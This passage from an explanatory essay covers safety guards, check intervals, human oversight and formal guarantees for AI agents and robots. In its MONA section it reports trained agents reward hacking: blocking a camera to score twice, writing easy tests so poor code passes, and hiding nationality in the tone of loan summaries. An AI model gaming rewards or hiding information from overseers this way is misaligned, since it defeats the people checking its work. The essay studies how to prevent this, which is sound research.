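If a guard works because of what its forecasts contain, scrambling them should remove the benefit. Zhao and colleagues kept the veto in place and altered the forecasts in five ways. They removed the explanation, replaced it with irrelevant text, damaged its key words, replaced it with filler of about the same length, or reversed the whole forecast, including the verdict on whether the action was risky. They also tried replacing the forecast with the result of running the action in a *sandbox*, a separate copy of the environment. These are some of the results for the Qwen agent:

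| Feedback | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The forecasts may still have been useful in this experiment, because the guard kept its original verdict when irrelevant text replaced the explanation, and so could block actions that the world model had judged risky. The same is true of every other alteration except the reversal. For Qwen, a relevant explanation seems to have mattered more for finishing the task than for safety, perhaps because an agent that isn't told why the guard blocked its action has to guess what to do instead. GLM followed a similar pattern. Gemini became less safe and completed fewer tasks when the explanation was missing, irrelevant or damaged, so it probably used the content.

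The results with reversed forecasts are more troubling. The guard blocked actions it had judged safe and allowed those it had judged risky, yet Qwen's safety score was higher than with normal forecasts. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety while its completion score fell to 4.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule. Similarly, the robot policies in *ManiGuard* that never touched a relevant object looked safe for that reason. An ordinary veto may also improve safety partly by reducing how much the agent gets done, or by making it reconsider. Separating these effects would require comparing the guard with one that blocks the same share of actions at random, which the study did not do.

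Replacing forecasts of the next action's consequences with correct results from a sandbox helped only one of the three agents tested this way. Gemini's safety rose from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion improved slightly, but safety hardly changed for Qwen or GLM. Violations continued later in the runs, since a correct result for one action doesn't ensure that the agent will choose the next one well.

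There is better evidence for forecasts in guards that learn to use them. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, trained one model both to summarise how a run will continue and to judge whether it is safe. Training rewarded summaries that matched the real continuation and led to correct judgments. On LPS-Bench, a test of long computer tasks, the rates of successful attack were:

| Guard | Successful attacks |
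|---|---|
| None | 84.2% |
| Trained without forecasts | 21.1% |
| Trained with forecasts, but not given them in use | 16.3% |
| Full guard | 7.5% |
| Given a summary of the true future | 5.3% |

Most of the protection came without any forecast, but adding forecasts removed more than half of the remaining successful attacks. Forecasts also seem to matter in DreamGuard. When Lin and colleagues removed its prediction of the next state, false alarms on ASSE-Security rose from 9.8% to 25.4%, while the share of unsafe runs it caught barely changed. So the November results cast more doubt on guards that give an untrained agent a written forecast than on forecasting itself.

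### How a 94% accurate guard can be mostly wrong

Suppose the folder agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are unsafe. A guard catches half of the unsafe actions and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones.

| | Unsafe actions | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 49 |
| Allowed | 10 | 931 |

The guard classifies 941 of 1,000 actions correctly, so it is 94% accurate. But it misses 10 of the 20 unsafe actions, and 49 of its 59 alarms are false. A guard that allowed every action would be 98% accurate. If false alarms occur independently, a harmless 20-action task has a 64% chance of being blocked at least once.

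Many of a guard's alarms are false, mainly because unsafe actions are rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with formalising this problem for security alerts, and cites one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts related to real attacks. *StepShield* (2026) calculates the effect for agents. In its test set, 8.1% of runs were unsafe. A guard caught 95.4% of these and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the safe runs, so about 60% of its alarms were correct. If only 2% of runs were unsafe, about 26% of the same guard's alarms would be correct.

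Safety benchmarks can understate the share of alarms that are false because they contain so much unsafe behaviour. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), only 638 of 4,054 alarms on one benchmark were false. A company whose agents rarely do anything dangerous should expect a much higher share. If a person has to review each alarm, false ones also use up that person's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make oversight less safe.

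### What to demand of a guard

A buyer should ask for separate recall figures for the next action, for actions several steps later, and for delayed effects of the current action. A perfect score on 20 unsafe examples would still be consistent with a true miss rate of about 14%.

Evaluations should give a separate figure for false alarms, calculated at the rate of unsafe actions that the buyer expects in use. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) sets a useful example by reporting needless interruptions and missed hazardous actions separately. Evaluations should also report task completion alongside both.

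The comparison should also include a good guard that makes no explicit forecast. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one in wide use, a classifier that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. The classifier blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while human testers caught 13.6%. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. If a predictive guard costs several times as much to run, it should catch delayed harm that a classifier like this misses.

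Finally, the developer should test the guard with scrambled forecasts. For the clearing robot, the developer could run the same simulated dinners with the real forecasts, with forecasts taken from other tables, and with random blocks at the same rate. The substituted forecasts should replace the guard's verdicts as well as its explanations, since changing only the text would leave its original judgment in place. If the robot breaks the same number of glasses and clears the same number of tables in all three tests, the forecasts are adding computation without improving the results.

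## Setting how long an agent may act between checks

However good a guard's forecasts are, a camera or a person still has to observe the real table. The clearing robot's owner therefore has to choose a *check interval*, the number of moves the robot may make before the next observation, after which it reconsiders its plan.

### Planning many moves and carrying out a few

Engineers also call model predictive control *receding-horizon control*, because the end of the plan moves further ahead each time the robot replans. The method needs two numbers: how many moves to plan, and how many to carry out before looking again. If the robot plans 20 moves and carries out 6, it works like this:

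1. Photograph the table and estimate where everything is.
2. Use the world model to find a good plan for the next 20 moves.
3. Carry out the first 6 moves.
4. Discard the other 14 and go back to step 1.

Planning the 14 discarded moves is still useful, because a six-move plan would miss delayed harm such as the robot's elbow knocking a glass off on move 15. The forecast of those later moves only has to be good enough to help choose the first six.

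A new photograph resets the error in position. However far a glass has ended up from its predicted place, the next plan starts from where the camera finds it. Other errors remain:

- **Hidden state.** The camera still can't tell how full an opaque jug is.
- **Damage.** A photograph of a broken glass doesn't mend it.
- **A wrong goal.** If the robot is clearing away medicine that should stay on the table, each new photograph only helps it do so more precisely.

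The owner and the robot therefore need separate check intervals. The robot can use its camera to correct positions many times a minute, but someone who knows about the medicine has to notice if it is going to the wrong place.

### Six moves, ten moves or no limit

The formula for error growth gives the robot's interval. If the task tolerates an error of D, the one-step error is ε and the growth factor L is not 1, the bound stays within the tolerance for up to

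n = ln(1 + D(L − 1)/ε) / ln L

moves, rounded down. When L = 1, n is simply D/ε. With a tolerance of 10 mm, the results are:

| Growth factor | ε = 1 mm | ε = 0.5 mm |
|---|---|---|
| L = 0.8 | no limit | no limit |
| L = 1 | 10 moves | 20 moves |
| L = 1.2 | 6 moves | 8 moves |

At L = 0.8 the error never exceeds 5 mm, so this bound doesn't limit the number of moves between checks. The robot should still look occasionally, because the bound doesn't cover unexpected events such as a cat jumping onto the table. At L = 1.2, doubling the model's accuracy allows only two more moves between checks.

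These figures assume a perfect photograph. If the camera misplaces the glass by 1 mm, the interval at L = 1.2 falls from 6 moves to 5, and with a 2 mm error it falls to 4. If the camera's error is as large as the tolerance, checking more often won't help.

The robot can also use each photograph to check its values for ε and L. After six moves at L = 1.2, the glass should be within 9.9 mm of its predicted place. If it is 15 mm away, ε or L was too low, and the robot should immediately shorten the interval between photographs.

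The tolerance should also be smaller before a step that nobody can undo. Suppose that on move 11 the robot lowers a glass into a slot with 3 mm to spare, and a miss would break the glass. At L = 1.2, the robot can make at most two moves after its last photograph, including the one that lowers the glass. If it takes photographs after moves 6, 12 and 18, it could be off by 7.4 mm at the slot. Taking them after moves 6, 9 and 15 instead reduces the possible error there to 2.2 mm with the same number of photographs.

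### When checking more often makes a robot worse

Experiments with real robots show that a shorter interval can make them less likely to finish a task, even though the calculation seems to imply that it is always at least as safe. Many robots now use a *vision-language-action model*, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into a chunk of perhaps 50 small actions. As *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026) explains, the robot carries out the first few in open loop and discards the rest. Each action lasts a fraction of a second, so these intervals are not comparable with the dinner-table moves.

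In *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four fixed intervals and one variable interval between checks on a real robot arm. At each setting, the arm attempted each of three tasks (placing a cube in a tray, stacking cubes and pressing a button) 30 times.

| Actions between checks | Average success | Replans per attempt |
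|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 70 |
| 10 | 41.1% | 37 |
| 30 | 40.0% | 12 |
| 50 | 36.7% | 7 |
| Variable | 74.4% | 13 |

The shortest interval gave the worst results. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports one possible reason, from tests of a similar policy on a conveyor belt. The policy barely moved during the first few actions of each chunk. When it replanned too soon, the scene had hardly changed, so it predicted the same slow start again and stayed nearly still. It did best with 15 actions between checks, while an earlier version from the same training did best with 5.

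Waiting for the next plan also caused failures. With 10 actions between checks, policies that stopped the robot while they computed the next plan succeeded in 20% of trials. Methods that computed it while the robot kept moving succeeded in 60% to 75%. On the fastest belt, a cube travelled 5 cm per second, so it could move the full distance of a 10 mm tolerance in a fifth of a second. When objects move by themselves, designers should therefore set the interval in seconds as well as in actions.

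Kim and colleagues use a forecast to vary how long the agent acts between checks. For each possible number of actions, their system predicts the policy's internal representation of the scene afterwards and produces a score estimating whether the policy could still finish the task. The agent stops at the last action before the score drops below a threshold. In simulation, the full system succeeded 94.7% of the time, compared with 84.6% for a version that scored the actions without the forecast.

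Other researchers use different signals. In *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026), the robot continues while the predicted results of several candidate plans agree. *Rethink Before You Execute* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether the next actions would keep the task progressing at the expected rate.

But a variable interval doesn't always help. Li and colleagues tested a method that replans sooner when the policy's proposed actions vary widely, and it never beat the best fixed interval. They point out that a policy can propose nearly the same reach each time even when the object is about to move away. The method also had to generate several candidate chunks, which delayed the next chunk, whereas Kim and colleagues' scoring took under 3 milliseconds.

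The variable interval's 74.4% is encouraging, but the objects in that test stayed still, and the system had learned from the robot's successes and failures at the same tasks. It also scores plans only on whether the task will succeed, so a plan that knocks over another glass on the way to the rack could still score highly.

### Spending a person's attention

A photograph costs the robot almost nothing, but a person's attention is expensive. Suppose each check takes a person c minutes, the agent makes a mistake on a share h of its actions, and every action it takes after an unnoticed mistake costs d minutes to put right. With k actions between checks, the average cost per action is about c/k + hdk/2. This is lowest when

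k = √(2c/(hd))

If checking the agent that tidies a shared folder takes 1 minute, its mistake rate is 1%, and each action after a mistake takes half a minute to undo, the best interval between checks is 20 actions. If each of those actions takes 50 minutes to undo, the best interval falls to 2. Because the best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the mistake rate, an overseer who estimates that rate at a quarter of its true value will choose an interval only twice as long as it should be.

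The formula works only if the person notices the mistake at the next check and someone can repair the damage. If the agent is about to erase the only copy of a file, the person has to check before it acts, because even an immediate check afterwards would be too late to save the file.

### Approving conditions instead of an outcome

Instead of approving a predicted video of all 20 moves, the owner could approve a set of conditions under which the robot may continue:

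- Stop if the cup is not in the gripper.
- Replan if any object is more than 10 mm from its predicted place.
- Move the arm away if a hand comes within 400 mm.
- Leave medicine and anything that is burning alone.
- Ask before pouring a drink away.

The gripper condition would catch hallucinated grasps like those in *WorldOracle*. It needs no forecast, because fingers that close completely can't be holding a cup. But it detects a failure only after it happens, which is soon enough if the cup is still on the table and too late if it is falling. Conditions also depend on working sensors and on someone having thought of the danger.

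Several 2026 proposals put similar conditions on an agent's authority. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) starts from the view that controlling which resources an agent can reach is easier than controlling everything it might do. It distinguishes several kinds of limit. The folder agent, for example, might have access to only one project's files (conditional delegation) and only until 6 pm (temporal delegation). It might pass work to one other agent, which could not pass it on (depth-bounded delegation), and need approval from two colleagues before deleting anything (group delegation). *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) adds a signed credential that expires at a set time unless the owner revokes it earlier.

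*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) links these limits to reversibility. In its framework, the delegator and the agent agree before work starts on how often the agent will report. An agent can hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, it gets permissions only when needed and only for the length of the task, sometimes after a person approves. The system can automatically give a failed subtask to another agent if the subtask is reversible, but must stop immediately or call a person if it is irreversible and critical.

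This is a sensible basis for an overseer's rules, though Tomašev and colleagues present a framework rather than test results. A time limit also doesn't cap the damage, because an agent with permission to delete files until 6 pm can delete them all at 9 am. Limiting the number of deletions, or keeping a backup the agent can't reach, would protect the files better.

### Approving steps by foresight

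An agent that learns by trial and error may find a harmful strategy that no condition catches because each step looks harmless. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way the designer would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", to prevent multi-step reward hacking.

Suppose the clearing robot earns a point for each glass that a camera sees entering the rack. It might learn to turn the camera away while it takes a glass out, then turn it back and put the same glass in again. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it:

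r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Turning the camera therefore earns credit for the extra points it makes possible. In MONA, the action earns only

r₁ + A₁

Here r₁ is the immediate reward and A₁ is the overseer's approval, a judgment of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing what the step led to. If the owner sees no good reason to turn the camera, turning it earns the agent nothing, even if the owner never works out the trick.

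Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, its measured score was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

In another experiment, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its own summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

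The last setting was a small grid in which an agent could block a camera and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released results for one version, the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs with ordinary training and in none with MONA. The MONA agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

In the further loan test that matters most to anyone who approves actions using a world model, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgment with a simulated outcome. A fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the result determined the approval. Hidden references to nationality came back because the summaries that led to high scores again earned approval. An owner who rewarded the robot's steps because a predicted video ended with a clear table would create the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval has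 to depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on its consequences.

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. For this reason, and because developers could still detect most reward hacking, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. If the robot received its reward as soon as the camera image looked like a clear table, it would still be rewarded for standing a tray in front of the camera.

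The quality of the approval matters too. Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the grid with a trained classifier. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that it is safe. Longer training might help, since Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work.

MONA suggests another limit on the check interval. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. An owner might understand "put this glass in the rack" but not a list of 400 joint movements, even if the world model predicts each one to within a millimetre.

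### Why digital safeguards weaken in a kitchen

People who oversee software agents can often avoid relying on forecasts. They can test a clean-up script on an exact copy of a shared folder, restore the original from a backup if something goes wrong, and hold a deletion until someone has reviewed it. These methods don't always work, because nobody can unsend an email or make an exact copy of another company's server.

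In the kitchen, each of these safeguards is weaker. A dry run is a simulation or a predicted video, with the model's errors included. Rollback means trying to put things back, which works for a misplaced plate but not for a broken one. The log records only what the robot's sensors detected, so it may show a successful grasp that never happened.

Events can also happen faster than a reviewer can respond. A glass falls 750 mm from the table to the floor in about 0.4 seconds. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 280 metres in the 10 seconds that a remote operator might need to understand a video feed.

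Stopping can be dangerous too. A software agent that pauses before deleting a file usually does no harm, but a robot that freezes with a paper napkin above a candle may start a fire. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. Revoking a robot's permissions as soon as something looks wrong could cause the accident the overseer wants to prevent. The robot should keep the permissions it needs to reach a safe state.

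### Fallbacks, filters and a smaller operating area

Engineers can address the problem of stopping by giving the robot a *fallback*, a safe way to end each part of the plan. Before lifting a glass, the robot might find a clear patch of table where it could put the glass down at any point on the way. It starts the next group of moves only if it has a fallback for them. But the fallback also depends on the world model. If the model doesn't include a wet patch on the table, the glass may slide when the robot puts it down.

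A *runtime filter* is a separate, usually simpler program that can override the policy, for example by moving the arm away whenever a hand comes too close. Suppose the arm moves at 0.5 m/s, the filter takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm brakes at 2.5 m/s². The arm travels 50 mm before braking and another 50 mm during the 0.2 seconds it takes to stop. A hand approaching at 1 m/s moves 300 mm in the same 0.3 seconds, so the filter has to act when the hand is at least 400 mm away.

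This calculation needs a forecast of only 0.3 seconds, so it avoids most of the errors of a long rollout. But the filter has to detect the hand, and if it uses the same camera and recognition software as the policy, both may miss a hand in an oven glove. A separate depth sensor would make the filter more independent. Even a perfect distance filter would let the robot throw away medicine, because that involves no dangerous movement.

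The remaining option is to restrict where or when the robot may work. The owner could let it clear away plastic plates but not glasses, or work only at tables without candles. This requires the least forecasting, because the robot never enters the situations its model handles badly. However, it makes the robot less useful, and someone or something has to recognise the boundary reliably.

Restricting the area first is probably the best choice for an overseer with limited evidence. Filters can then handle fast, simple hazards inside it, and fallbacks can handle interruptions. The overseer can widen the area as real evidence accumulates and narrow it again if the robot handles some condition badly.

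### Waymo's freeway suspension

California narrowed Waymo's operating area in this way in November 2026. The company, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas, had already had trouble with roadworks. In May, SFist (2026) reported that Waymo had taken its cars off freeways in four regions because of how they handled construction zones. Waymo also recalled more than 3,800 cars after its cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure*. Freeway rides resumed later in the year.

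The problem recurred on November 5, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from freeways. A spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the repeated entries into work zones posed an "imminent hazard" and had continued despite earlier restrictions and fixes. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, but kept its cars running on city streets.

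News reports don't establish whether the cars failed to see the closures, mispredicted what would happen or chose a bad plan, so the case is weak evidence about world models in particular. It is better evidence that a good average record can hide a condition the system handles badly. Waymo cites an 82% reduction in injury-causing crashes compared with human drivers, and that figure can be accurate even if its cars are unreliable around roadworks.

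Most freeway driving involves no roadworks, so the ban costs passengers many trips that would have been safe. But construction closures move and may not appear on a map, so a ban on entering them would depend on the cars' ability to recognise them, which is in doubt. Freeways are easy to map, so the DMV can enforce a ban on them without relying on that ability.

A fleet's operator also has to consider that cars running the same software can make the same mistake. Once one car has entered a road closure, the operator could send the others around it without waiting to find out why the first car went in. The California DMV already has a similar rule for emergencies, which requires manufacturers to direct their fleets to leave or avoid an area when an emergency official tells them to.

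Potter reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101. The lack of harm is relevant, but construction crews work on foot in these zones, so waiting for an injury would be a poor way to measure the risk. We also can't calculate a failure rate from the number of incidents without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly.

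Before it reopens the freeways to Waymo's cars, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no timetable. If the standard were fewer than one wrongful entry per 1,000 closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 representative encounters with no wrongful entries to show with 95% confidence that its cars met it.

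## Judging a safety guarantee that rests on a world model

Collecting thousands of real encounters takes a long time, and some may end in an accident. The clearing robot's maker might prefer to offer a mathematical proof that the robot will break a glass in at most one dinner in a million. The proof can be correct even if the owner's risk is much larger, because it applies to a model of the kitchen, which may differ from the real one.

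### What the proof covers

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of safety-critical AI should provide quantitative guarantees, which they would produce from a world model and two other components:

- A *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* checks the AI against the specification in the world model, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

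The world models in earlier sections give one set of probabilities for each state and action. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, a world model can return many sets of probabilities, any of which might be the true one. For the clearing robot, these might cover every level of friction from a dry glass to a soapy one. The guarantee then has to hold for all of them. If M is the set of possible models and π is the robot's policy, the verifier has to show that

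P_m(harm | π) ≤ δ for every m in M

Suppose a dinner takes 20 moves, and in every model each move has at most a 1 in 20 million chance of breaking a glass. The verifier gives any state with a broken glass a score of 1, and any other state a score equal to the number of moves left divided by 20 million, so the dinner starts at one in a million. It then checks that no move raises the score on average in any model. If none does, the average score at the end is at most one in a million. Because a dinner with a broken glass scores 1 and no score is negative, the chance of a breakage is also at most one in a million. Mathematicians call a score that never rises on average a *supermartingale*.

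Such a score can be very hard to find but is much easier to check. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can check a formal proof, so people can use a proof that an AI found without having to trust the AI. However, the figure of 1 in 20 million is a property of the models, and checking the proof cannot show whether the figure is true of the kitchen.

Dalrymple and colleagues also grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. A world model that is a trained black-box simulator is at level 1 of 5, and most of the video models that robot makers now use probably belong there. A level 3 world model represents causes and probabilities and has been fully audited by human experts. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, and a strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the method can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has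 yet to cover. Ordinary testing and automated red teaming are at lower levels.

The proof also covers only the harms in the specification. If the specification mentions only broken glass, the robot can throw away the medicine without violating it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a general definition, in which an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and another action would have led to a better outcome. Somebody still has to choose the default, and the choice affects what counts as harm. Pouring away a guest's wine is harmful if the default is that the guest finishes it, but not if the default is that the guest has no wine.

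### When the real kitchen is outside the model

Let η be the chance that the real kitchen matches none of the models in the set, perhaps because steam has left a film of water on the gripper that no model includes. The proof then offers no protection, and in the worst case the robot is certain to break a glass. The total risk is therefore

P(harm) ≤ δ(1 − η) + η ≤ δ + η

If δ is one in a million and η is 1%, the bound is 1.0001%. A better proof that lowered δ to one in a billion would still leave the bound at about 1%, but halving η would nearly halve it. An owner who is told only the one-in-a-million figure could underestimate the risk by a factor of 10,000.

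The true risk may be well below the bound. If the robot breaks a glass in 5% of dinners in kitchens outside the set, the total risk is about 0.05%. But the 5% figure would have to come from experience in real kitchens, since the proof applies only inside the set.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a related formula for longer tasks. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 2,000, this lower bound is 99% for a 20-move dinner and 61% for 50 such dinners, or 1,000 moves.

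### The critics' case

In effect, Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that η will be large for most of the dangers people worry about. One of Dickson's examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the lander fail. The proof didn't cover the landing, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. Eliminating that fifth would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

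Biology is much harder to model than a landing. One proposed use of guarantees is to show that a DNA sequence is harmless, which Dickson thinks would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, compares the proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

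A reader commented that Dickson's post attacks an exaggerated version of the idea, because a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens doesn't need a simulated body. That is a fair reply about the synthesiser, but Dickson's objection does apply to an AI that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose, which would verify that a sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit.

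Part of the dispute is about the word "guarantee". Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. Dickson also discusses bridges, but stresses that engineers' models produce estimates. The proposal's formal definition accepts a limit on the probability of failure, so Dickson goes too far in reading it as promising failure rates of zero. Still, a limit that holds only inside a model is closer to what Dickson calls an estimate than the word "guarantee" suggests.

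Dickson also objects that the buyer of a machine has no simple way to confirm that it matches the one described in the proof, with the same circuits and no manufacturing defects. This objection would apply even if the model were perfect. The clearing robot's owner has the same problem if a repair shop fits a different gripper.

### Allowing for a wrong model

The most direct reply is to make the set of models deliberately broad. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, which nobody can predict accurately. The robot's designers wouldn't need to know where a guest will reach, because the verifier would check every movement a guest might make. This reduces η but usually increases δ, since a broader set includes worse kitchens. The figures here are invented to show the trade-off:

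| Set of models | δ | η | Bound on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.0001% | 1% | 1% |
| Broader | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| Very broad | 5% | 0.01% | 5% |

The middle set gives the best guarantee, even though its δ is 100 times that of the narrow set. The very broad set might include guests who grab the robot's arm without warning, and no useful way of carrying a glass is safe from that.

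Designers can also narrow what they guarantee. A guarantee covering only plastic plates on a dry table needs a much simpler model than a guarantee covering a whole household. Limiting how long the guarantee lasts also helps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

A developer can also withdraw the guarantee when an assumption fails. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system for signs that its world model is inaccurate, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over. If the monitor caught 90% of model failures in time and the backup were safe, an η of 1% would contribute only 0.1% to the risk. But some signs appear only after the system has made the move they would have warned against, as in Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor example.

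The monitor should also be independent of the system it watches. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 uses will fail together once in a million uses if their failures are unrelated. But if 5% of one safeguard's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as steam on both cameras, they will fail together about once in 20,000 uses.

Dalrymple and colleagues have two more general replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. The first is that an AI could pose a serious danger only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which suggests that accurate enough world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a verifier has to cover everything the AI might do, while a dangerous AI needs to predict the results of only one plan and can pick one whose results are easy to predict. People might also be unable to audit the AI's own model.

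Their second reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps because an outsider can challenge a stated friction range. But some methods need fewer assumptions than others. For example, a trial in a real kitchen takes place under the true friction, even if nobody has measured it.

### ARIA's move towards software

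The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

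The programme has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency abandoned a competition to develop specialised AI for the work because general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, writes in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million set aside for the competition went to building tools instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

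ARIA cancelled its planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical processes, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. Of the programme's changes, this one matters most to a robot's owner. The first-round projects continue. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and begun testing tools with companies. The programme now focuses mainly on cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

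In December 2026, ARIA was still building and testing its main product, an open-source toolkit that groups of AI agents would use to write models and proofs. The theory behind the toolkit is closely related to the glass example. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on supermartingale certificates at the University of Birmingham and on world models that combine several levels of abstraction at the University of Sussex.

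Proofs about software have become easier to produce. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes how a team used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into the proof language Lean, then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would soon solve the harder problem of modelling the physical world. The zlib result supports that expectation but doesn't test the doubt, because a file is already a string of symbols and the proof needs no physical model.

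ARIA's stated reasons for giving up on physical guarantees are mainly the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, rather than any failure of the guarantees. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices later. The programme therefore provides little evidence either way about whether such guarantees would work for robots in kitchens. ARIA's funding call also includes a red team for adversarial evaluation, which is sensible because an attacker can look for whatever the proof left out.

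### What 3,000 clean trials establish

Real trials offer a different kind of evidence, and the figure of about 3,000 encounters for Waymo comes from a short calculation. If a system fails once in 1,000 trials on average, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 2,995. A company that sees no failures in that many trials can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. For other low rates, the number of trials is about 3 divided by the rate. A single failure raises the requirement by more than half:

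| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a car drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. "Probably" is a weak standard, because a car that failed exactly that often would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Reaching 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million miles would take about 3 million miles without an intervention.

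Trials alone are a slow way to rule out very rare failures. At one dinner a day, a single robot would need about 8,200 years to show that it breaks a glass in fewer than one dinner in a million. A fleet of 10,000 robots could do it in 300 days, provided nobody changed their software in the meantime.

But 3,000 dinners without a failure would already support a limit of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit that the proof gives when η is 1%. The proof adds more than the trials only if the company has good evidence that its models cover its customers' kitchens.

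The two kinds of evidence work well together because a proof lists assumptions that the company can check at every dinner. Suppose one assumption is that friction stays above 0.3, and the robot's sensors record 0.25 at 12 of 3,000 dinners, but no glasses break. A count of broken glasses would reveal no problem, but the sensor records would show that the model was inadequate at 1 dinner in 250. The company could then widen the set of models and redo the proof before anything broke. This works only for assumptions about things the robot can measure.

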